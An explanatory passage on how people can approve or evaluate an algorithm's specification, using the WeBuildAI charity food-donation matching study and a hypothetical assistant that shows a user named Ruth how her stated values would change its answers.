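People can approve of a process without accepting its result as their own. The charity's final algorithm used each participant's model to rank the possible recipients, then combined the rankings by Borda count, with 46% of the votes going to the charity's staff. One volunteer, whose priorities were poverty, income and access to food, learned that the staff gave these less weight. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the charity less, which a survey about fairness alone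 would have missed.

Developers could show people what a specification does before asking them to approve it. The WeBuildAI researchers ran their final algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Human dispatchers had given about 5% of the donations to the half of the organisations that received least, and the algorithm would have given that half about 20%. It would also have shortened the typical trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Donors and volunteers can judge these results without understanding the algorithm's weights.

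An assistant could do the same for Ruth by showing her how it would have answered her last fifty questions under each version of her values. She could then see that "don't frighten me" had removed a warning about her tablets, and change the sentence. But those questions might not include a request from her daughter for a talking likeness, so her approval wouldn't cover that request.
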